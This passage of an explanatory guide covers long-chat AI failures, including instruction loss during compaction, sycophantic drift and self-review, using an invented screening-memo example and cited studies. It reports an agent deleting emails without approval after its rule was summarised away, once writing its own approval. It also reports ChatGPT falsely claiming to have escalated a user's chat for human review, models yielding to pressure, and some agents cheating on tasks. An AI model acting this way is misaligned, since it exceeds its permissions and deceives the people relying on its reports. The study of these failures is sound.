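| Enrolment of the trial misreported in reply 9 | 1,400 | Trial report |

The analyst has to check each entry against its source, because no program computes the right answers. Şenol expects model-written summaries to work less well than the verified record, and a wrong entry would go into every later request.

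The models in the experiment received the record instead of the transcript. If the analyst pastes the table into the old chat, the old price and the wrong enrolment remain in the input, and the model can still use them in place of the correct values. Starting a new chat with the table is closer to what Şenol tested. The record works better for the memo's prices, dates and rules than for a judgement about how convincing a trial is, which is harder to reduce to one line.

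### Earlier requests that stop being followed

Models can also stop following standing instructions as a chat goes on, even if nobody changes them. *FronTalk* measures something close to this. In each of its 100 conversations, a simulated user asks for a website and then for additions and changes over ten turns. Each request comes with checks that a program can run by using the site, such as whether a "Like" button raises the counter.

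The forgetting rate is the share of earlier work that is lost by the end:

forgetting rate = 1 − (checks from turns 1 to 9 that the final site passes) / (checks from turns 1 to 9 that passed when the model first built each feature).

If 30 checks passed at first and the final site passes only 24 of them, the rate is 20%. The table gives results for four of the 20 models, in per cent. The first column is for all the requests in one message:

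| Model | Checks passed, one message | Checks passed, ten turns | Forgetting rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 51.4 | 56.0 | 21.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 77.5 | 45.5 | 22.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57.2 | 75.0 | 4.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 60.0 | 24.7 | 34.5 |

Forgetting usually happened when several requests concerned the same part of the site. The user might ask for one button in a section and later for another, and the model would rewrite the section's code without the first button. The requests did not conflict, so the model could have satisfied both.

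This forgetting is different from the general decline with longer inputs. *FronTalk* separated the two by also checking each new feature at the turn when the model built it. Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-R1 built new features well at first but much less well in later turns, as the transcript grew, while GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro held up fairly well. GPT-4o nevertheless lost about a fifth of its earlier work, so a model can cope with a long transcript and still undo what the user asked for before. *FronTalk* describes forgetting as a problem for all the models, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's low rate suggests that better models can largely avoid it.

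The user's earlier requests were always in the input, because the software removed only the model's oldest replies when a conversation grew too long for the context window. Repeating all the earlier requests at each turn still cut GPT-4o's forgetting rate from 21.4% to 6.3% and raised the share of checks it passed from 56.0% to 62.3%. A request near the end of the input evidently had more effect than the same request further back.

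Having the model test its work helped even more. In a method called AceCoder, the model tries out the website after each turn, checks it against every request so far and rebuilds it if something fails. This reduced forgetting to 0.4% and raised the share of checks passed to 65.3%. When the model tested only the newest request, the forgetting rate was still 16.1%. An analyst could copy the method by having the model check each new draft of the memo against every standing rule, one at a time, although a rule about which trials to include is harder to test than a button. An AI agent also graded the websites, and it agreed with human graders on about 80% of the checks.

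### How models still finish long software tasks

These failures seem hard to reconcile with what models can do in software. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's ability by its 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in time a skilled person would take, at which the model has an even chance of success. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives GPT-5 a horizon of around 2 hours and 17 minutes. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present METR's November update and describe the abilities that matter for AI research as improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

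Long software tasks require a model to keep track of earlier steps. METR gives the example of debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what they have already tried. METR does not count searching 10 million words for specific details as a long task, because many people could split the work.

One reason for the contrast is that METR tests much newer models than Şenol and *FronTalk* did. The work also differs. A program that contains a mistake often fails when the agent runs it, and the error message goes into the transcript next to the latest step. In Şenol's dialogues, the model got no sign that an answer was wrong.

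Software also keeps much of the current state outside the chat. METR gives each model tools through a scaffold, a program such as Claude Code or Codex that lets the model read and change files. If the model changes a price in a file from 40 to 30, the file contains only 30, much like the verified record in the warehouse example. The model can reopen the file to check the current value and write notes in another file about what it has tried. A time horizon measures the model and its tools together, so how much each of these differences helps is uncertain.

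Even a 16-hour horizon means only that a model succeeds about half the time on tasks that would take a person 16 hours. Agents usually finish much faster and in fewer steps than a person, so the horizon is a poor measure of how many turns or tokens a model can handle. On tasks of around two hours, close to its own horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

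The number of hours is uncertain too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The speed of improvement barely changed, but a consistent error in those times as large as the differences between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A 16-hour horizon could then be anywhere from about 7 to 37 hours. Equal multiples of human time also don't represent equal steps in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

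Models do less well on tasks whose results can't be checked automatically. METR's new tests included some tasks that depend on judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

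Parts of the memo could work like a software task. The analyst can keep the cost calculation in a spreadsheet, so that a new price updates every total and the old price disappears. The analyst can also extract the enrolment and number of deaths from each report in a separate chat, which keeps similar figures from other trials out of the transcript. But deciding whether the trials together justify a national programme requires all the evidence at once, and no error message will appear if the model has overlooked an unfavourable result on page 200.

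## Losing instructions and facts when the chat is summarised

The analyst can ask about the unfavourable result on page 200 and get a correct answer as long as the result stays in the transcript, but compaction can remove it from the model's input.

### How a summary replaces the transcript

Applications usually start compaction when the transcript fills 90 to 95% of the context window (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026, *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*). The invented memo would reach 95% of a 200,000-token window at turn 40. The software then sends the model the whole transcript with a fixed request to summarise it, and the summary replaces the transcript in every later request. Some applications try milder steps first, such as deleting old search results.

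If the chat fills the window again, the software summarises the first summary together with the newer messages. It could go back to the stored full record, but that is slow and expensive. Tirmazi and colleagues calculate that condensing 800,000 tokens of history into 100,000 with Claude Fable 5 would cost $13 and take at least 26 minutes. So in practice, a rule that the first summary leaves out is also missing from the second, unless someone has repeated it in the meantime.

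The user may not notice that a summary has left out an instruction or fact, because the next reply is as fluent as the last one. OpenAI's programming agent Codex displays a warning that repeated compaction (summarising the chat to shorten it) can make the model less accurate, but the warning doesn't list what has been lost.

A summary can omit facts needed later because the model writes it before anyone knows the next question. At turn 40, nothing in the chat indicates that the analyst will ask at turn 52 how many people dropped out of one small trial. The model is typically asked to summarise whatever it needs to continue, such as its progress and next steps. Salle and colleagues suspect that this is why rules disappear, since a model can continue a task without them, though not correctly.

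### The inbox experiment

A side constraint is a standing instruction about how to do a task, such as "change nothing until I confirm". In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, reported that an assistant called OpenClaw had started deleting her emails even though she had told it to check with her first. The deletions reportedly began after the chat was summarised.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) set up a similar situation in *Lost in Context Compaction*, using gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The inbox held 460 emails, or about 157,000 tokens. The user asked the agent to go through all of them and suggest deletions, but not to act until told. Compaction happened at 100,000 tokens, before the agent could finish. The scripted user then wrote "Keep going" or something similar, and never approved a deletion.

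The researchers ran the task 20 times up to the point of compaction, then continued each run five times, using a different phrase each time, which made 100 sessions. The agent deleted nothing before compaction. Afterwards, it deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary had lost the rule and in 2 of the 25 where the summary had kept it.

Repeating the rule in the first message after compaction cut the number of cases where the agent deleted email without the user's approval from 30 to 13. In one of the 13, the agent wrote its own approval and then deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation and deleted emails at the same time. The deletion tool had no approval step. Software that waited for the user's click before deleting would have stopped all of these deletions.

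The experiment covers one model, and its 100 sessions share only 20 summaries, so the percentages are less certain than they look. It also has no sessions that passed 100,000 tokens without compaction. Some deletions might have happened anyway, although the difference between 28 of 75 and 2 of 25 suggests that the missing rule was the main cause.

### How often standing instructions survive

Wang and colleagues then tested 15 side constraints in three kinds of long transcript: ordinary chats, work by agents that use tools, and long research tasks. They put one constraint in the user's first message, compacted the transcript, and had GPT-5.4 judge whether the summary still contained it. In a check of 50 summaries, a person agreed with every verdict. These are the percentages of constraints that survived:

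| Model and summary request | Agent with tools | Research | Ordinary chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E4B, Anthropic's request | 12.5 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, Anthropic's request | 2.1 | 1.1 | 3.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b, Anthropic's request | 18.5 | 8.4 | 1.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b, OpenClaw's request | 36.3 | 19.6 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Anthropic's request | 53.7 | 26.0 | 28.3 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, OpenClaw's request | 88.4 | 98.0 | 6.7 |

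OpenClaw's request has a heading for constraints and preferences, while Anthropic's is a more general request for anything helpful. The researchers also tried two methods that don't write summaries. One keeps only the last five turns, and the other deletes less informative words. Both lost practically every constraint.

The study's headline figure of 17% is the average of all these results. GPT-5.4-mini's six results average 50%, even though its transcripts were more than twice as long as the others. The remaining 18 results average 6%. The study tested none of the largest commercial models as summarisers, so 17% is a poor estimate for them. The ordinary chats were also artificial. Each joined about 128 separate conversations on average, so a rule from the first could easily look irrelevant by the end.

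Transcript length made a large difference. With the best summarisers, about 90% of constraints survived in 10,000-token transcripts of agents with tools, and the share fell steadily as transcripts approached 100,000 tokens. The summaries hardly grew with the transcripts, so at 100,000 tokens they were on average 182 times shorter than the text they replaced.

Constraints near the end of a transcript survived summarisation more often. When gpt-oss-120b summarised agents' transcripts using OpenClaw's request, constraints survived 36% of the time at the start, 57% in the middle and 80% at the end. Wang and colleagues think this is because text close to the summary request, which comes last in the input, gets more attention. Calling a constraint important or repeating it helped somewhat, but the benefit of repetition levelled off after about 30 repeats.

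### Stronger models and real sessions

Salle and colleagues tested stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on software and research tasks that take hours. In one test, the agent had to rebuild a program without copying the original, going online or wrapping the original in new code. On average, the first summary was missing about one of these three rules, and the tenth was missing about two. Claude Opus 4.6 lost an average of 0.5 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 lost 1.8 and the older GPT-5.3-Codex lost 2.7. Some agents cheated, but they had started before the first summary, so the missing rules can't explain why.

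However, compacting earlier and more often made no measurable difference to task scores for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The goal stayed the same throughout, and the agent could use its files to recover most of what a summary left out, but the rules were not in any file.

The researchers also examined 44 real programming sessions in which users had given 269 instructions before a compaction. The next summary kept 81% of them. It lost only 6% of the instructions about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone.

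The 81% helps balance the 17%, but it covers more than side constraints. More than a third of the instructions described features to build, which are part of the task itself. Excluding those, the summaries kept roughly three-quarters of the instructions. The 81% also covers only the first summary after each instruction, and later summaries can lose more. The analyst's rule about trials without a published protocol is an instruction to leave something out, the kind these summaries lost most often.

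### Keeping the rules in a separate list

Asking the summariser to preserve every constraint helps, but not enough. In the ordinary chats, this raised the constraints' survival rate from 1% to 25% for gpt-oss-120b and from 3% to 38% for Qwen3-30B-A3B.

Wang and colleagues preserved many more constraints by recording them separately from the summary. A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, checks each user message as it arrives for an instruction that should outlast the current request. If it finds one, the software adds a one-sentence version to a list, which it attaches to the end of the summary after compaction. The list contained 90% of the constraints in ordinary chats, 94% in the agents' transcripts and 95% in the research tasks.

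The list also made the model more likely to follow the constraint. The researchers gave gpt-oss-120b questions with one answer that complied with the constraint and one that broke it. In the agents' transcripts, the model chose the compliant answer 46% of the time with no constraint, 65% with the constraint at the start of the full transcript, and 96% with a summary and the list. The list therefore repaired the damage from compaction and also moved the constraint to the end of the input, where this model was much more likely to follow it.

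As the researchers describe it, the software only adds to the list, so a rule that the user later withdraws would stay there. The analyst's own table of current facts and rules avoids this problem if she keeps it up to date and pastes it in again after each compaction.

### How short can a summary be?

A list works for rules because there are few of them. Facts are harder, and Tirmazi and colleagues prove how much space they need. Suppose Alice has the whole chat and may send Bob a single message. Bob then receives a question about the chat and must answer it using only the message. Mathematicians have worked out how long the message must be for many kinds of question. The proof shows that the shortest adequate summary has exactly this length, however good the model is, because writing the summary is Alice's task and answering from it is Bob's.

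The simplest case is remembering which items were on a list. A well-known solution is a Bloom filter, a row of bits that all start at 0. For each item on the list, a formula gives a few positions in the row, and the program changes those bits to 1. To check an item later, the program looks up its positions. If any of those bits is still 0, the item was not on the list. If all are 1, it probably was, but other items may have changed the same bits by chance, which produces a false positive.

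For N items and a false-positive rate of ε, any method that never misses a listed item needs at least N × log₂(1/ε) bits in the worst case, and a Bloom filter needs about 1.44 times as many. With 15,000 items and a rate of 1%, that is

1.44 × 15,000 × log₂(100) ≈ 144,000 bits,

or about 18 kilobytes.

Tirmazi and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 a list of 15,000 web addresses (about 500,000 tokens) and compacted it with Anthropic's own service. They stated in the request that later questions would only be about whether a given address had been on the list. In three runs, the model then got 50.5%, 53.5% and 55.5% of the answers wrong, while guessing would get 50% wrong. With the full list still in its input, it got 2% wrong.

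The summaries were about 1.8 kilobytes long, a tenth of what the Bloom filter needs for a 1% false positive rate. A Bloom filter of that size would still be wrong on only about a third of the questions. The model had used the space to describe the list in general terms, mentioning fake PayPal pages, well-known websites and Canadian hockey.

Few analysts would ask such questions about 15,000 arbitrary addresses. The memo might draw on 40 trials, whose names would easily fit into a summary, so an error rate of 50% is weak evidence of how well the model would retain them. The result is more relevant to details nobody has marked as important. For example, the analyst might ask at turn 52 whether any trial reported a particular rare complication. The summary would have to list every complication in 375 pages of reports for the model to answer every such question.

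### Exact figures and exceptions

Zahn and Chana (2026), in *Facts as First-Class Objects*, measured how quickly exact figures disappear. They gave models invented measurements of how strongly drugs bind to their targets, had them summarise the text to a set length, and asked for individual values. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Compression | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Opus | GPT-5.4 |
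|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 95 | 100 |
| 2 times shorter | 25 | 10 | 80 | 0 |
| 5 times shorter | 0 | 20 | 45 | 20 |
| 10 times shorter | 0 | 5 | 15 | 0 |
| 20 times shorter | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

GPT-5.4 did better with a summary one-fifth the length of the text than with one twice as long, so the individual numbers are noisy. The text was close to a worst case because almost every word mattered, whereas a trial report contains plenty that a summary can leave out. Zahn and Chana promote their own system for storing facts outside the chat, which gives them an interest in finding large losses.

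Another of their results suggests the opposite but is hard to believe. After Claude compressed 2,000 facts into about 3,000 characters, it answered 8 of 20 questions correctly. If that rate held for all 2,000 facts, the summary would have to contain 800 of them, at fewer than four characters each. For the other 12, Claude replied that it didn't have the information and did not invent an answer.

Lost exceptions are harder to notice, because nobody asks about them. Zahn and Chana placed 20 unusual project decisions in a conversation of 88 turns, such as a limit of seven retries when three is normal. Of these, 91% survived one round of summarising, 62% survived two and 46% survived three. The model used the usual defaults in place of the lost decisions, without any sign of doubt. The high figure for the first round fits what Wang and colleagues found, since this conversation was only about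 23,000 characters long, well under 10,000 tokens.

A summary can also change how certain a fact appears. In *CompAct-Bench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) took 200 tasks that an agent had solved in all three runs, stopped the agent partway and replaced its history with a summary a tenth as long. Twelve recent models wrote the summaries. The agent then completed 56.7% of the tasks on average, and 68.5% with the best summariser, Claude Opus 5. Sometimes the agent repeated work that the summary had left out. Other times the summary presented tentative evidence as settled, and the agent stopped too early. In the memo, a summary could turn "one small trial suggests a benefit" into "the test reduces deaths".

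Part of this loss may come from the test allowing the agent no more steps than the original run took. The differences between tasks are more informative. When the researchers compacted the history later in the run, success in programming rose from 64% to 86%, because more of the finished work was already in files. In web research, where the evidence existed only in the history, success fell from 53% to 35%. The memo is closer to web research, unless the analyst saves findings in a separate document while working.

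### Different summaries of the same chat

The analyst can't predict which facts a summary will keep, because the same model summarises the same text differently each time. In *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving*, Cim, Topcu and colleagues (2026) had four open-weight models summarise identical text ten times. When the text was 4,000 tokens long, the standard deviation of the summaries' length was 20 to 34% of the average. At 96,000 tokens it was 43 to 172%, and the summaries were also less similar in content. These models are small or old by late-2026 standards, and the amount of variation may well differ in newer ones.

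The summaries also became shorter relative to the input, averaging 48% of the original length at 2,000 tokens and 3% at 96,000. Cim and colleagues got longer summaries by splitting the text into blocks and summarising each one separately, and these preserved more of the information needed to answer questions. The analyst could do something similar by asking for a summary of each trial report before the context window fills up, while it is still possible to check the figures against the reports.

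Good average accuracy after compaction offers limited reassurance because, as *What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026) points out, it cannot show which future question will fail. Scores did not improve when Salle and colleagues saved the full history in a file that the agent could open, although keeping the original text available should help in principle. In *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context* (2026), four recent models went back to archived text after at least 3.5 to 18.6% of compactions, depending on the model. Often they may not have needed it, but a model also has no reason to look for a rule if nothing in the summary indicates that it existed.

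### Memory across separate chats

ChatGPT, Claude and some other assistants can also carry information from one chat to the next. The software saves notes or a summary from earlier chats and adds them to the input of new ones. None of the compaction experiments tested these features, so their percentages don't apply directly. But the software still has to choose what to keep, and this is probably harder than in compaction because it has to choose before anyone knows what the next chat will be about.

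Starting a new chat is also a less effective fix when memory carries over mistakes from the old one. If the saved notes include the wrong enrolment figure of 4,100 from reply 9, the new chat will start with it. Before starting again, the analyst should switch the memory off, or read the saved notes and delete anything wrong or out of date.

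## Drifting towards the user's view

A model can have every document and rule in its input and still reach a conclusion that the evidence doesn't support. It may call the trials of the screening test inconclusive at turn 30, then call the same evidence strong after the analyst mentions the minister's preference.

A model can drift towards the user's view because its training rewarded approval, because the user keeps objecting, or because the transcript has filled up with text favouring one side.

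### Sycophancy and proper updating

Sycophancy is agreement against the evidence. For questions of fact, *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) defines it as a shift from the answer the model would otherwise have given towards a mistaken belief that the user states without support.

Models should change their answers when they get good new information, so the definition of drift has to exclude those changes. Shapira and colleagues judge a change by how well it was supported at the time, regardless of whether the new answer turns out to be right.

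Suppose the model has written that the trials don't show whether the test prevents deaths. The analyst replies, "I've worked in screening for twenty years, and I'm sure it saves lives." If the model now writes that the test saves lives, the change is unwarranted, even if a later trial proves the analyst right. If the analyst instead pastes in a longer follow-up of the largest trial, which reports fewer deaths among people who took the test, the model should revise its conclusion. That revision would be warranted even if someone later found a mistake in the follow-up.

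### Why models agree

Developers train models partly on judgements of which replies are better. Shapira and colleagues cite earlier work showing that people, and the automated raters that stand in for them, prefer replies that affirm the user. Training can therefore reward agreement even when the user is wrong.

In *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, Parikh (2026) looked for this effect in four series of open models, saved at different stages of training. In every series, the stages after pretraining made models more likely to agree with a preference the user had stated. For OLMo 3.1 32B, stating a preference raised agreement by 19 percentage points before the model was trained on comparisons between replies, and by 42 points afterwards.

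Shapira and colleagues argue that approval is only part of the explanation. They gave four recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, multiple-choice questions that the models could answer correctly, and added a claim supporting a wrong answer. The models adopted the wrong answer far more often when the claim came from an apparently credible outside source, such as an expert or a reference work, than when it came from the user. The results changed little when the researchers told the models that only an independent grader, rather than the user, would see the answer. The models seem to treat any claim in their input as evidence, and to give some claims too much weight.

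Sycophancy is hard to remove without side effects. In one test where half of the suggested answers were correct, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. When the suggestion came from a source described as trustworthy, Opus 5 still adopted it only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5. An analyst who chooses a model because it resists pressure may find that it also rejects good corrections.

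The conversations in *FIGS* are more reassuring on this point. One of its rules requires models to change their position when the user supplies relevant new facts or reasoning, and no model broke this rule in the 16 test runs. The sources in the other experiment only asserted an answer, which may explain the difference.

### How many turns it takes

In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) counted the turns until a model gave in to the user. In 100 conversations, the opening question contained a false assumption, for instance that traffic lights detect cars with weight sensors in the road. Claude Sonnet 5 then played a user who never accepted the correction and made a new argument at every turn, up to turn 25. In another 100 conversations, the opening request for advice assumed that a stereotype was true.

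Claude Sonnet 5 also judged how firmly each reply held the correct position, on a scale from 4 down to 0. Only a 0 counted as a collapse, which meant that the model had stated the false assumption as a general truth. These are the percentages of conversations that had collapsed by a given turn:

| Model | False fact, by turn 5 | False fact, by turn 25 | Stereotype, by turn 5 | Stereotype, by turn 25 |
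|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51 | 97 | 41 | 62 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50 | 92 | 30 | 55 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42 | 74 | 9 | 21 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25 | 65 | 0 | 20 |

The figures for false facts include 2 to 8% of conversations in which the model didn't give the correct position even in its first reply. When models gave way in conversations about false facts, GPT-5.6 Terra did so at about turn 9 on average and the other three at about turn 5 or 6. A test that stopped after five turns would have missed most of GPT-5.6 Terra's failures.

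When a model gave in to the user, its written reasoning often still contained the correct position. Tang and colleagues found this in 50 to 89% of the cases they examined where the reasoning was available, depending on the model and the kind of question. In the conversation about traffic lights, DeepSeek V4 Pro gave in at turn 12, although its reasoning described agreeing with the user as a lie.

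Tang and colleagues take this as evidence that models give way to please the user. That is hard to reconcile with the finding that the audience makes little difference, but the experiments applied very different amounts of pressure. Shapira and colleagues added a single claim, while the user in *SPINE* objected up to 24 times. The kind of objection also mattered. Emotional appeals weakened the model's position in 44.3% of the turns that used them, compared with 20.0% for appeals to logic, however faulty.

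Few analysts would defend a false claim for 24 turns, so these rates overstate drift in ordinary work. Claude Sonnet 5 was the simulated user, the judge and one of the models tested. A person who checked 100 of its verdicts agreed with 88.

*FIGS* tests newer models under milder pressure. Over five turns, a simulated user repeats a request, mentions personal experience or pushes back. Grok 4.6 failed 26.2% of the 390 sycophancy scenarios, GPT-6 Astra 27.4% and Gemini 3.8 Flash 64.4%. Five of the eight models failed roughly half or more. The researchers wrote two versions of each scenario and preferred the one that a model had already failed, so failures should be less common in everyday conversations.

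The most common failure was giving in to pressure without new evidence. A system prompt that told the models to put accuracy first cut GPT-6 Astra's failure rate to 3.1% and Gemini's to 7.4%. With this prompt, the models more often ignored or misrepresented the feelings users had shared, which matters in a personal conversation but very little in an evidence memo.

### Beliefs before and after a long task

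A model's position can also shift when the user isn't arguing with it. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models a question, gave them a long task and then asked the same question again. They measured beliefs only through the models' outputs. They tested stated beliefs by having the model choose between two opposing statements, and behaviour by having it choose an action that implied a view. For example, picking a vegan restaurant suggests support for veganism.

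In some tasks, two models debated a moral dilemma or a possibly unsafe request for ten rounds, or one model tried to persuade the other. In others, a model read up to 80,000 words of political writing, or did its own online research, and answered 51 questions on issues such as gun control. The table shows the percentage of answers that changed. Gemini and Grok took part only in the reading and research tasks.

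| Model | Debate, stated belief | Debate, behaviour | Reading, stated belief | Reading, behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 40.6 | 13.5 | 10.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 | 40.0 | 18.4 | 17.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 | 23.9 | 12.2 | 9.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 | 17.8 | 6.7 | 15.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | – | 13.0 | 25.6 |
| Grok 4 | – | – | 27.2 | 23.3 |

Behaviour also changed, though often by a different amount than stated beliefs did. When a model tried to persuade GPT-5 or Claude, their stated beliefs changed mostly in the early rounds, while their behaviour kept changing throughout the conversation. Online research changed between 1.7 and 10.8% of stated beliefs, fewer than reading did, perhaps because the research software kept only short excerpts and summaries.

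Not all of these shifts are sycophancy. An opponent in a debate may have had a good argument, many moral dilemmas have no agreed answer, and the safety requests were ones on which the models already disagreed. Some of the smaller changes may be due to chance. But chance wouldn't explain why the models' stated beliefs moved consistently towards the politics of the text they read.

To find out whether particular facts had caused the shifts, Geng and colleagues hid the sentences most relevant to each question. In this smaller test, Grok 4 still changed at least 83% of its answers after reading conservative texts. The researchers conclude that the general slant of a text matters more than its specific information. However, Grok 4 also changed at least 77% of its answers when it read only the relevant sentences, so the test doesn't settle which matters more.

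All six models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. Still, the result is a reason for caution about the memo's 375 pages of trial reports. If most of these reports come from trials that the test's manufacturer paid for, the transcript is already tilted towards the programme before the analyst expresses an opinion. Each favourable draft the model writes can then make the next one more favourable through self-conditioning.

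### The Allan Brooks transcripts

When a chat goes on for weeks, a model's agreement with the user and its fabrications can reinforce each other. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) analyses more than a million words of conversation between ChatGPT and a user, Allan Brooks, with his permission. For nearly a month in 2025, ChatGPT encouraged Brooks to believe that he had discovered critical weaknesses in the internet and that the fate of the world was in his hands. It urged him to report the weaknesses to the National Security Agency and other government bodies.

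Brooks built on each invented discovery. He treated it as real in his replies, which became part of the transcript, so the next invention fitted what was already there.

The pattern continued after Brooks realized the discoveries were false. He told ChatGPT that OpenAI needed to know, and it replied that it was escalating the conversation for internal review. When he asked whether this was true, ChatGPT insisted that it was and said it had also raised a flag manually. A few hours later he asked about the report's status, and it told him a human would review the chat as a "high-severity incident". OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT can't trigger such a review or see whether automatic systems have flagged a chat.

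A single case can't show how often this happens, but it does show that asking a model to confirm its own statement is a weak check, because the confirmation may be invented too. If the analyst asks whether the model has compared every figure with the trial reports, a "yes" is no evidence that it has.

### What OpenAI has changed

OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline at first but, many messages later, give a reply that breaks its safety rules.

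OpenAI has since trained ChatGPT to recognize warning signs that emerge gradually, according to its *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026). A separate model writes short safety summaries so ChatGPT can consider serious warning signs from earlier chats. In the company's tests of long conversations, safe responses improved by 50% in cases involving suicide or self-harm and by 16% in cases involving harm to others. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, so these percentages don't show how often the safeguards still fail.

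The changes described there cover only self-harm and harm to others, so they are no reason to expect a model to keep its assessment of a screening test independent of an analyst's.

### A poor reviewer of its own conclusions

By turn 60, the model's input contains the analyst's arguments, the minister's preference and the model's own earlier agreement. If the analyst then asks the model to review the memo's conclusion, all of this can influence the answer.

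Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, tested how much the setting matters. They took questions on which two models had given different answers and showed one model the other's reasoning. In one version, the reasoning came from the user as an objection to the model's answer. In the other, the model saw both answers side by side in a new chat and chose the better one. The table gives averages for eight models, in per cent, and includes an objection with no reasoning at all:

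| How the model met the other answer | Gave up a right answer | Gave up a wrong answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side by side in a new chat | 31 | 56 | 25 |
| User's objection, with full reasoning | 45 | 66 | 21 |
| User writes "The answer should be C" | 76 | 93 | 17 |

The last column best shows how useful a reviewer is, because a good reviewer gives up wrong answers and keeps right ones. The flat assertion changed the most answers but was the least useful of the three. The new chat had a modest advantage, with the exception of GPT-4o mini, which changed its answer more often in the side-by-side comparison. These models are also old by late-2026 standards.

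Starting a new chat does not guarantee a good review. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, technical documents and presentation scripts, and had Claude Opus 4.6 look for them. A review in a new chat found 27% of the errors, and a single review in the original chat found 28%. The review in the new chat raised fewer false alarms, but its overall score was not significantly better than the single review's. It did clearly better than a second review in the original chat, which found 23%.

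Song initially reported a clear advantage over the single review also, but withdrew that conclusion after finding that the records of one run couldn't be verified. The experiment also didn't involve a user who had spent hours arguing for a conclusion, which is when a new chat should help most. For now, the evidence about pressure and accumulated text supports using a new chat more strongly than direct tests of reviewing do.

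### Asking a neutral question

The analyst can bring her opinion into a new chat through the wording of her first message. *Ask Don't Tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the same claims written as questions and as statements. Sycophancy was almost absent for questions and 24 percentage points higher for statements, and the models agreed more when the user sounded more certain. Having a model turn the statement into a question before answering reduced sycophancy more than telling it not to be sycophantic. The prompts were single messages about debatable topics, so the effect may be smaller for questions of fact or later in a chat.

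Models tend to agree more with a choice when the user has already stated a preference for it. Parikh asked 106 models about personal choices, such as what to name a cat. Adding "I've settled on Luna" before the question raised agreement in 105 of them, by 24 points on average. Many recent models resist a leading question that ends in "right?", but they still agreed with the stated preference.

Even when the user states no preference, the wording of the question affects the answer. Models said yes 71% of the time to "Should I go with Luna?", 48% of the time to "Is Luna the better choice?" and 31% of the time when the question included both cat names. Parikh asked about each option in turn, so the 71% rate means that models often approved both.

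Having the model argue from the other side may also help. In *SWAY*, Bhalla and Gligorić (2026) told models to consider what they would answer if the user had suggested the opposite. This reduced sycophancy to almost zero in six models, and they still responded to genuine evidence. A plain instruction to avoid sycophancy helped less and sometimes backfired.

To check the memo, the analyst could open a new chat with memory switched off, paste in the trial reports and ask, "Do these trials support paying for the test, or not?" She should leave out the draft, her own view and the minister's. If the answer differs from the memo's conclusion, she needs to find the evidence behind the disagreement. Arguing with the new chat until it agrees would repeat the drift towards her view. A matching answer is modest support at best, because the model may misread the same trial the same way twice.

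## Whether errors can be noticed without an expert

An expert who compared the invented memo with its 375 pages of trial reports would notice the wrong enrolment in reply 9, but the comparison would take days of expensive time. The analyst would prefer a cheaper check. She could watch for signs of trouble in the chat, have the model review its own work, have a second model judge it, or ask a careful colleague with no medical training to read the memo.

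### Signs of trouble in the chat

The analyst doesn't have the right answers, so any warning must come from something else, such as the model contradicting itself. Şenol looked for such warnings in the 100-turn dialogues about budgets and stock, where accuracy collapsed. At each turn, GPT-4o-mini answered the question three times from the same transcript. Şenol measured how often the final answers agreed, how similar the written reasoning was, and how coherent it was, meaning how rarely one step contradicted the step before it. All the measures run from 0 to 1:

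| Measure | Turns 1–5 | Turns 81–100 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| Similarity of the reasoning | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Coherence of the reasoning | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| Agreement of the final answers | 0.79 | 0.64 |

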